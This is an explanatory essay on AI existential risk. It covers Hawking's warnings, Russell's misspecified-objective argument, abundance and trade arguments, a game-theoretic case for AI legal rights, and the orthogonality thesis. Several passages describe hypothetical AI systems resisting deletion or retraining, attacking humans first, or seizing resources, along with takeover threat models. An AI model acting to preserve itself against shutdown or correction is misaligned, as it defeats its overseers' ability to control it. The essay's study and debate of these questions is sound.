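# Is Advanced AI an Existential Risk? Hawking's Warnings and the Case Against Them

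## What Hawking warned of, and the argument behind it

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, known for his work on black holes and his best-selling book *A Brief History of Time*. From 2014 until his death, he warned in articles, interviews and speeches that artificial intelligence (AI) could end the human race. Philosophers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Other examples would be a large enough asteroid impact or a permanent worldwide tyranny. A war that kills millions usually falls outside the definition because the survivors can rebuild.

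Hawking did no research on AI. Most of his argument came from mathematicians and computer scientists who had made it before him, but because he was famous, it reached people who had never read their work.

### What he said, from 2014 to 2018

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published an article about AI in The Independent on 1 May 2014. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, and their colleagues were the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article was prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman computer, and began with the benefits of AI. Everything that civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, they reasoned, so tools that magnify intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in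 human history, but that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

Hawking and colleagues then ordered the risks by how soon they might arise. They put autonomous weapons first, economic upheaval next, and last a machine that could outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons beyond human understanding. The short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, they wrote, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that hardly anybody outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem.

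Hawking gave his best-known warning in December of that year, when an interviewer asked him about the new word-predicting software in his speech system. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his reply that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He explained that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". His argument is about competition between species and includes no claim about the machines' goals.

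Ten months later he gave a different reason. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted the answers he posted on Reddit on 8 October 2015. One questioner, who taught AI, wrote that classes regularly turned to the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, and that the media often presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented his warning. He wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", because a very capable machine would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He compared humanity to ants living in a valley that will be flooded for a hydroelectric project. The person in charge bears the ants no ill will, but they drown. *Stephen Hawking* (Griffin, 2015) reported his answers the same day under a headline about AI wiping out humanity, which illustrated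 his complaint about the media.

Hawking continued to present AI as both a hope and a danger. On 19 October 2016 he opened a research centre in Cambridge with a speech recorded in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He hoped that AI would help to eradicate disease and poverty and undo some of the damage that industry had done to nature, but he also feared that it might develop "a will of its own" in conflict with the human one. He expected powerful AI to turn out either better or worse for people than anything else in their history, and said that "we do not yet know which". Detrick (2017) reported in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* that Hawking, in Lisbon in November 2017, called himself optimistic about harmonious relations between people and AI, provided that people prepared for the dangers.

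His last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after his death. According to Quartz's *Stephen Hawking's last book gives just two options for a positive future*, he held out only two hopes for humanity, good use of AI and settlement in space.

Hawking's Reddit answers added the argument about "competence" to his earlier warning that humans would be "superseded", though readers sometimes take them as a change of mind. *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, the chapter on AI in Hawking (2018), includes both the old sentence about slow evolution and the new one about malice, a few paragraphs apart. The second argument is much better. On Reddit, a biologist had raised the obvious objection to the first, that living things compete because natural selection shaped them to reproduce, and a machine has no such history. Hawking agreed, but replied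 that a machine designed by people can have any goals, and that whatever trouble it causes must come from what it does to reach them. Without some explanation of that kind, the earlier warning gives no reason to expect that humans would be superseded.

### The argument in five premises

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outdid the best physicists, programmers and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

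A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. If someone saves money for a piano because they want to play, playing is the final goal and money is an instrumental one. For the manager of Hawking's dam, considered only as a manager, electricity is the final goal and flooding the valley is an instrumental one. Killing the ants is a side effect of the flooding, so the manager's lack of malice does not protect them.

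An AI system is misaligned when it has goals that its makers or users did not intend or would not want. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the owner's cat. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the word more narrowly, for goals that conflict with human interests.

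Hawking's remarks over these years form an argument with five premises, though he never set it out in steps. Critics dispute each premise.

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence. No physical law, Hawking argued, prevents particles from computing better in some other arrangement than they do in a brain. The computer scientist Mark Bishop denies the premise, on the ground that computers manipulate symbols without understanding anything.
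2. They may then improve themselves quickly. Hawking took this from the mathematician Irving Good, who described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts it, because he expects each further improvement to be harder to find.
3. Their goals may differ from ours. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that being clever does not make a machine want anything, and that competent engineers would not build one with ruinous goals.
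4. Such goals would give them reason to act against us. Here Hawking cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal makes survival and resources useful. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, traces the urge to dominate to evolution and sees no cause to expect it in machines; other critics speak of a "Hawking fallacy", since a rational machine would have no reason to do harm.
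5. They would have the power to succeed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer that intelligence is not the same as power, which people can withhold from a machine.

The dam story illustrates three of these premises but assumes they are true. The builder does not share the ants' interests, the anthill is in the way, and the ants can do nothing about it. The analogy makes the argument vivid but does not support it, because a critic who thinks people could keep control of a machine will reject the comparison between people and ants. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, took a similar view in 2014, when he told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", though he admitted that nobody could know what would follow once a machine exceeded human intelligence. In the book, Hawking describes the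 belief that people will stay in charge in almost the same words and adds that he is "not so sure".

Some objections address an argument Hawking did not make. Charlie Ortiz, then head of AI at the software company Nuance, said in Live Science's 2014 article *Stephen Hawking* that the fear assumed that species grow more violent as they grow more intelligent, whereas people had become kinder. Hawking's argument assumes only that intelligence does not reliably bring concern for people, not that it brings violence. If Ortiz were right that intelligence brings kindness, and if this held for machines as well as people, that would be a serious objection to the third premise.

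A reply in The Conversation to the Cambridge speech misses Hawking's point in a different way. It imagines a computer in charge of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. The computer mistakes a reactor meltdown for a Soviet attack, interprets the tremor in the president's voice as a sign of coercion, and launches the missiles. The reply concludes that AI is more likely to go wrong through incompetence than malice. That danger is real, and fairly crude software could pose it, but the computer in this example fails at its task, while Hawking feared a machine that succeeds.

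The stronger the conclusion, the more likely its premises must be. Hawking hedged his warning with "could" and "we do not yet know". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further and predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. It also spells out a step that Hawking left tacit, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals. The paper's prediction requires every step to be likely, while Hawking's warning requires only that none be very unlikely, so an objection that defeats the prediction may not defeat the warning.

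### Russell and King Midas

Russell has done more than Hawking's other co-authors to turn the warning into a technical claim. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) starts from his field's definition of intelligence, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. In what he calls the standard model, people supply the objective and the machine works out how to reach it. Russell thinks the trouble starts when people supply the objective, because outside games and laboratories hardly anyone can state one completely and correctly.

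His favourite illustration is King Midas, who in the Greek myth wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got his wish, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. This happened because Midas worded his wish badly and something very capable carried it out literally, without any malice or malfunction.

*Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, from AI Impacts, records a mathematical form of the same point. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be terrible. For example, suppose Hawking's valley has 100 hectares, of which *x* are flooded and *y* stay dry, so that *x* + *y* = 100, and the machine's score rises with *x* alone. The score is highest at *x* = 100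 and *y* = 0. Dry land disappears because it competes with the reservoir for the same hectares, even though the score doesn't penalise the presence of ants. A clumsy system might stop at *x* = 60, and the ants would survive. Neglected variables aren't always pushed to extremes, though, because the machine has no reason to change one that has no bearing on the score.

Russell and Hawking agree on most of this. Both rule out malice, both think that nothing in physics stops machines from overtaking people, and both expect a capable machine to protect itself and gather resources to complete its task. Russell also quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". They disagree about the "will of its own" in Hawking's later speeches. Russell's argument doesn't require a machine to form its own purposes,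 because the ones people give it are dangerous enough. It also doesn't require rapid self-improvement, because a machine that engineers had slowly made superhuman would raise the same problem. Refuting the intelligence explosion is therefore not enough to refute Russell's argument.

He also proposes, as a remedy, that a machine should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what they are, and should treat people's choices and requests as evidence of those objectives. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot announces the plan and doesn't disable its off switch, an owner who knows what she wants will stop the bad plan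 and allow the good one, so waiting is worth 6. A robot already certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting. The calculation also depends on the owner judging well, and Russell lists human irrationality among the unsolved problems.

The Midas story fits some systems better than others. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to produce language, then usually train it further to be helpful. Such a model can explain why nobody should cook the cat. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, nevertheless applies the story to badly thought-out prompts for advanced AI. Ngo and colleagues warn that a system could learn goals during training that nobody chose and carry them into situations unlike any it trained on. If so, better-worded wishes would not be enough, since the machine might understand the wish and still pursue something else.

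Like Hawking, Russell takes the benefits of AI seriously. He calculates that if general-purpose AI raised everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living for a developed country, the extra income would have a present value of $13.5 quadrillion. Potential gains that large help explain why he doubts that companies will stop voluntarily. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell spoke at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said he believed that the head of every main AI company wanted to disarm, but that none could do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the chief executive.

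## The case that a rational machine would have no reason to harm people

On 10 May 2014, nine days after Hawking and his co-authors published their article in The Independent, a blogger who writes as Singularity Utopia accused them of "the Hawking fallacy". The blogger thought that a superintelligent machine would be rational and so would have no reason to harm anyone, and that fear of AI is therefore a prejudice. The blogger applied the label to any fearful reaction to AI that is as intelligent as people, and chose Hawking's name as "an enduring warning against the folly of succumbing to prejudice". Cameron (2014) summarises the post in *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*.

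*AI Risk Analysts are the Biggest Risk* (Singularity Utopia, 2014), an essay from six weeks earlier, contains the full reasoning. The blogger was objecting to a suggestion by the astronomer Martin Rees, a founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Rees wanted machines to be "idiot savants", clever enough to help people but not to overthrow them. The argument against this has five steps.

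1. All intelligent minds share one logic. A machine that can reason, and that has all the facts, can ask why it is pursuing its goal, and would see that filling the world with paper clips is idiotic.
2. Conflict comes only from scarcity, whether of land, wealth or freedom.
3. A sufficiently intelligent mind can see that the universe holds enough for everyone. The blogger mentions two companies that planned to mine asteroids, and expects everything to be free by 2045.
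4. Such a mind therefore has no cause for conflict with people.
5. The danger lies in people who restrain AI out of fear, because a machine might fight for its freedom.

Sharing a logic does not mean sharing a goal. Two chess players can agree about every rule and every calculation and still want opposite results. Whether a very intelligent machine would find its own goal idiotic is a separate dispute about what intelligence is, and the blogger assumes the answer. (The essay doesn't claim that the machine would discover moral truths and obey them, which would be a different argument.)

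A machine with no reason to fight people could still have a reason to do something that harms them. In Hawking's example, the manager of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without any malice toward the ants. Even if another valley would work just as well for the reservoir, the ants are spared only if the manager has some reason to choose it.

Singularity Utopia had emailed these points to the Cambridge centre in February 2014. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's academic project manager, replied that they were too busy to answer properly and recommended some reading, including Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives" for the point about universal logic. It was a good choice because Omohundro also assumes that the machine reasons well, and he derives the drives that worried Hawking from that assumption.

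Cameron, an English teacher in Spain who shares the blogger's enthusiasm for a technological singularity, found the idea of a friendly superintelligence appealing but replied that hoping for it doesn't change what might happen. People might also merge with their machines, leaving no separate AI to fear. Cameron denied that Hawking feared something he didn't understand, and recalled a lecture in which Hawking had imagined humanity's AI descendants colonising the galaxy. Cameron took the four scientists to be complaining that society hardly discussed the ethics of AI while armies and financial firms were building it, and called naming a fallacy after Hawking "both spiteful and unnecessary".

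"Fallacy" was also the wrong word. A fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, and neither Cameron's summary nor the March essay identifies one in Hawking's argument. The essay compares fear of AI with fear of foreigners, but explaining why people are afraid doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Whether there is enough for everyone

Scarcity causes many conflicts, but probably not all. Suppose two sisters inherit a house, and one wants to live in it while the other wants to knock it down. Having more houses would not settle the dispute, because each sister wants to decide what happens to this one. A machine and its makers could have the same kind of dispute over the machine itself, if the makers want to change its goals and the machine wants to keep them.

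Whether there is enough also depends on how much everyone wants. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine a machine whose final goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so the machine could always use another computer, and no amount of resources would be enough.

In a September 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested the abundance argument in reply to people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *r* at a distance *d*, so it catches π*r*² of the 4π*d*² over which the sunlight spreads. With *r* at 6,400 kilometres and *d* at 150 million kilometres, the Earth's share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors,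 called a Dyson sphere, and left a gap so that daylight still reached the Earth, it would give up that share of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would still say no. He does give to charity (one commenter put his gifts at around $100 million), but Yudkowsky's point is only that people don't spend even a tiny part of a fortune on a goal they don't have. An agent that places no value on humans has no reason to leave the gap, however small the loss.

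A machine might have limited goals, just as some people stop working once they have a million dollars. Yudkowsky replies that others still become billionaires, and that AI companies are looking for AIs with that kind of ambition. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

The better reply to Yudkowsky is that the machine may care about people slightly. If it values human survival at more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the value it places on the Sun's whole output, it leaves the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. One part in a billion would be enough, though people die if the machine gives their survival no value at all. Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay pressed this point. One complained that the essay had ignored Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argues that superintelligences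 might care a little about what happens to us. Another thought a machine might give humans some consideration merely because they already exist, which forces it to decide what becomes of them.

Other commenters doubted that a little concern would be enough. A machine might be willing to pay only a dollar for someone's survival, when keeping that person alive on a planet it would otherwise take apart costs far more. Or it might care about something close to people but not the same, and fill the world with tiny smiling faces or keep humans as pets. These objections don't refute Christiano, but they show that a machine would have to care about the right thing as well as care enough.

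The threshold depends on what the machine is short of. The Earth receives 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light but contains about one part in 450 of the planets' mass, a share roughly five million times as large. A machine that needed building material would therefore give up much more by sparing the Earth than one that needed sunlight. *On Eating the Sun*, a January 2025 essay, notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that computers need mass and energy. If a machine dismantled the Sun, a gap in the collectors would no longer let sunlight reach the Earth, and someone would have to supply artificial daylight.

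These fractions also apply only to a machine that already controls the solar system. Before that, nearly all the factories, mines and power stations it could use are on Earth, and people are using them. Sparing humanity would then mean giving up a large part of everything within reach. One of Yudkowsky's commenters added that energy obtained early is especially valuable to an agent that wants to expand across the universe, because probes that leave sooner can reach star systems that the expansion of the universe would carry out of range of later probes.

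So abundance would, at least eventually, let a machine that cares about people keep them alive with a small share of its resources, but it wouldn't make the machine care. A machine that did care would hardly need abundance to keep people alive. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

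### What trade guarantees

A machine that doesn't care about people might still have a reason to trade with them. According to the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in the early nineteenth century, two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 18 + 8 = 26 hours and Sylvania works 30 + 20 = 50. If they trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 16 + 9 = 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries get what they wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania five.

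Salib and Goldstein use the law of comparative advantage to argue that people could remain useful to machines that outdo them at every task. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, the machine that searches for primes might hire people to look after its servers and pay them in vaccine formulas. The machine can copy itself, so its time isn't scarce, but the chips and electricity each copy needs are.

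Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, but not with taking the other side's resources. Freedonia gains one hour from its deal with Sylvania. If it could spend one hour fighting to seize land that saved it three hours, it would gain two hours, so conquest would be better than trade. Yudkowsky mentions the Europeans who took land from Native Americans, and the horses that people sent to glue factories after cars arrived. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of feeding them.

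Salib and Goldstein argue that whether people would share the fate of the horses depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose energy is scarce, and a worker needs 100 watts to do a job that a robot can do on 50. The machine then loses 50 watts for every person it employs instead of a robot. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the worker's 100 watts hardly matter, and each job a person does frees chips for finding primes. Salib and Goldstein suspect that a powerful machine would solve its energy problems, perhaps by building fusion reactors. They admit that a machine short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

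In one reply to Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett argued that a rational machine would have reason to stay peaceful because violence has bad consequences for the attacker. Victims fight back, laws punish the attacker, and others, including other AI systems, stop trusting it. He observed that the United States could easily invade Costa Rica but has no good reason to if it would lose more than it gained. A completely selfish man might obey the law all his life for the same reason. Barnett also thought that a machine would gain very little by killing people for their atoms, since it could find atoms elsewhere.

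Barnett's critics answered that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology might kill everyone before anyone could resist, and lose almost nothing by doing so. Barnett accepted that killing people would then be rational for a machine that gained anything by it, but he doubted that its losses would be so small. Both sides therefore assume that a rational machine leaves people alone as long as it would lose more than it gained by attacking them. How much it would lose depends on what people, or others on their side, can do to it.

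### Whether fear would cause the conflict

Singularity Utopia also argues that people could bring about the war they fear by restraining AI. The blogger calls restrained AI a slave, recalls the American Civil War, and warns that a war to free the machines could be "spectacularly savage". But if every intelligent mind can see that conflict is pointless, an imprisoned superintelligence should see it too. If it would fight because people were in its way, reason alone does not keep it peaceful. People can also be in a machine's way without imprisoning it, for example by using land or electricity that it wants.

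The essay also argues that delay would lead to deaths, because old age kills about 36 million people a year and advanced AI could cure it. If both claims are true, a year's delay would mean 36 million deaths out of about eight billion people, or 0.45 per cent. If the delay lowered the probability of human extinction by more than 0.45 percentage points, it would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. The deaths are therefore a serious reason to hurry only for someone who already thinks that delay would reduce the risk by less than that.

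Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, develop a much more careful version of the claim that restraint leads to conflict. They expect AI systems to be misaligned, which Singularity Utopia thinks is impossible for a rational mind. They focus on systems of roughly human ability that plan ahead and have some chance of defeating humanity but might lose.

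Under present law, such a system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it. The owner has good reason to do so, because a system that shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals is less useful than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system can foresee this and may attack first, and people can foresee that too. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their goals.

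| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

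The game is a direct response to the idea that rational minds don't fight. Both players reason perfectly and know that peace would leave more for everyone, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein assumed payoffs that reward whoever strikes first, and they acknowledge that different payoffs could produce a different game.

A legal right not to be deleted might help a little by changing the payoffs. Suppose it makes humans treat an obedient AI better, so that when they exploit it and it obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to the 1,000 it would get from war, and the humans still prefer exploiting it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This works because the two payoffs total 5,000, enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. If the total were only 3,999, no division would satisfy both.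 Humans could also withdraw the right whenever it became burdensome, so the AI would have little reason to trust it.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would survive to enforce it, but courts can enforce a contract to supply a vaccine in return for computing time. Each deal leaves both sides slightly better off, and they can repeat it. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than either could get by attacking.

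| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This result also assumes that the players don't know in advance which deal will be the last. If they do, cooperation breaks down. Discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones, can make any number of deals insufficient. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and say that it would in general only increase the number required. But if each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Someone who discounts by 1 per cent per deal values endless trade at only 300. A constant risk that the trading partner will become useless has the same effect. The condition is easy to meet with thousands of deals a day and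 very hard to meet with one a year.

Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome in the second table, because an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Suppose lasting trade is worth *V* to it, and it puts the probability that humans will keep the peace at *p*. It prefers trade if *pV* is greater than 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). This requires *p* to be above one in six when *V* is 10,000, but above about 99.9 per cent when *V* is 5,001. For this reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant rights early, while AI systems are still weak, so that people show they mean to cooperate by giving something up.

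The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker might keep those earnings. Past deals would then not deter it, and it would compare what it could seize today with what it expected from future deals. If people became less useful as the machine grew richer and stronger, attacking them would gradually become more attractive than trading with them.

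Salib and Goldstein offer evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involves a party that could do without the other altogether and defeat it with little loss.

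The whole argument depends on an assumption about relative power. Giving rights to weak systems makes little difference, because people can control them anyway. Rights make no difference if a system could destroy humanity without risk and needed nothing from it. Salib and Goldstein write of that case, "We are dead either way." Their proposal is for the wide range in between. They describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. War is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so both should prefer a peaceful division. But if the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, war would be worth about 98 per cent of the total to the AI. It would then gain from peace only if people settled for 2 per cent or less.

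Rights might even help a system become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on chips or weapons. When an online summary of *AI Rights for Human Safety* appeared, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep some advantage in producing things the machines want. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up the proposal and suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for. It admits that responding to signs of misalignment by granting legal rights looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

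Singularity Utopia wanted to remove every restriction on AI, but Salib and Goldstein would keep several. They think that a right to self-improvement, a right to unsupervised copying or a broad right to privacy would make people less safe, and they would heavily fine AI systems that secretly made themselves more powerful. They also suggest preparing a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, so that a machine would always lose something it wanted if it attacked.

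## What intelligence means, and whether it limits a machine's goals

Singularity Utopia thought that a superintelligent machine would see that filling the world with paperclips is idiotic. Many people share this reaction. We would think a man was ill if he gave up food, friends and sleep to bend wire. It seems odd that something far cleverer than us could miss something obvious to a child. In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Morari (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip-making superintelligence a logical contradiction.

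In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it could ever affect. Human bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips, and people might try to switch it off, so it could have reason to kill everyone without hating anyone. Bostrom also imagines machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

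Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonal lines cross at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If intelligence runs along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point stands for a possible agent, so an agent's level of intelligence doesn't determine its final goal.

"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, admits that the thesis "taken literally, is false". In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), he also excludes goals so complicated that an agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down, or twenty years each time it checked what it wanted. None of these exceptions rules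 out the paperclip goal, which is short and doesn't mention intelligence.

Bostrom also says that the combination is possible "in principle". He explains in a footnote that he means logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be very hard. The thesis is therefore only that we can't infer sensible goals from a machine's intelligence, not that machines will have the goal of making paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) concludes that good goals will not appear automatically as a system gets smarter, so its designers have to build them in.

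### Possible, likely, or a result of present training

People who argue about orthogonality are often arguing about different claims. One is that a superintelligence with a bizarre or ruinous goal could exist. A stronger claim is that the superintelligences people build are likely to have such goals. A more specific one is that current training methods would produce such goals.

Armstrong mainly defends the claim that such minds could exist. He asks what would follow if there were some goal, G, that no superintelligence could have. A society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with goal G would have to fail, even if it had a million years and huge resources, and even if some powerful being threatened to destroy it unless it succeeded.

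Armstrong's best argument involves an oracle, meaning a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect an oracle to a much less intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine lists its options, asks the oracle how many paperclips each would lead to, and picks the option with the highest number. Together, the two pursue paperclips with a superintelligence's foresight. Anyone who thinks that great intelligence rules out the paperclip goal must therefore deny that people could build an oracle. The argument assumes an oracle with no aims beyond answering accurately, so the oracle would have no reason to refuse to help.

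He also appeals to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives, though no real computer could run it. A commenter on an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* objected that AIXI can maximise only a function of its sensor inputs, so it would pursue sensor readings that indicate paperclips rather than paperclips themselves. The published paper claims only that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal.

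Another commenter suggested that a machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that this ability might lead every such machine to the same goal. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should do this when nobody would expect it of mathematical ability. The commenter replied that how to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do, so the same skill might answer both. That is a real possibility, but the commenter offered no proof that it would lead all minds to the same goal.

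*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Armstrong argues mostly against an overly strong claim, that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. Orthogonality would also be false if large categories of goals were impossible for such machines. Armstrong concedes that his arguments are weaker against this more modest view and don't prove the thesis for machines people could build.

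Even if a paperclip-maker is possible, it may be very unlikely. In his draft, Armstrong said that people should treat nearly every goal as open only until they knew how a superintelligence would be built. He expected the thesis to "have pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the superintelligence's creation, because engineers could foresee either the goals they intended or particular mistakes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more guarded claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. If so, nobody about to release a very capable system should be extremely confident that its goals are safe.

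*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, accepts that a paperclip-maker is logically possible but argues that it would be unlikely to outcompete other agents. When agents compete and improve themselves, it argues, the most successful ones have goals that already involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open. The essay predicts that such agents would end up pursuing intelligence itself, and says they might not be compatible with people. But a paperclip-maker would also have reason to become more intelligent, to make more paperclips, so competition might not eliminate it.

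*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that present training methods may give a system a somewhat different goal from the one its makers intended, but doubts that the error would be drastic. For example, a game-playing system might learn to collect keys when it should be opening chests, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) presents data on current models as a challenge to orthogonality, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis because evolved intelligence is full of values. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, tentatively expects the thesis to hold for a superintelligence made by something like today's reinforcement learning, in which developers shape a system's behaviour by scoring it. Evidence about current models helps show what present methods would produce, but it cannot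 show that a badly behaved system is impossible.

### Two senses of intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to an end, whatever the end is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that nearly everyone counts this as part of practical rationality, but some philosophers think it is the whole of it.

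The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning and could, for instance, schedule every dentist visit for a Tuesday.

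If intelligence also includes the ability to judge ends, the man lacks some of it, and perhaps the paperclip-maker does too. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument for existential risk confuses these two senses of "intelligence". They set out the argument as follows.

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
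2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

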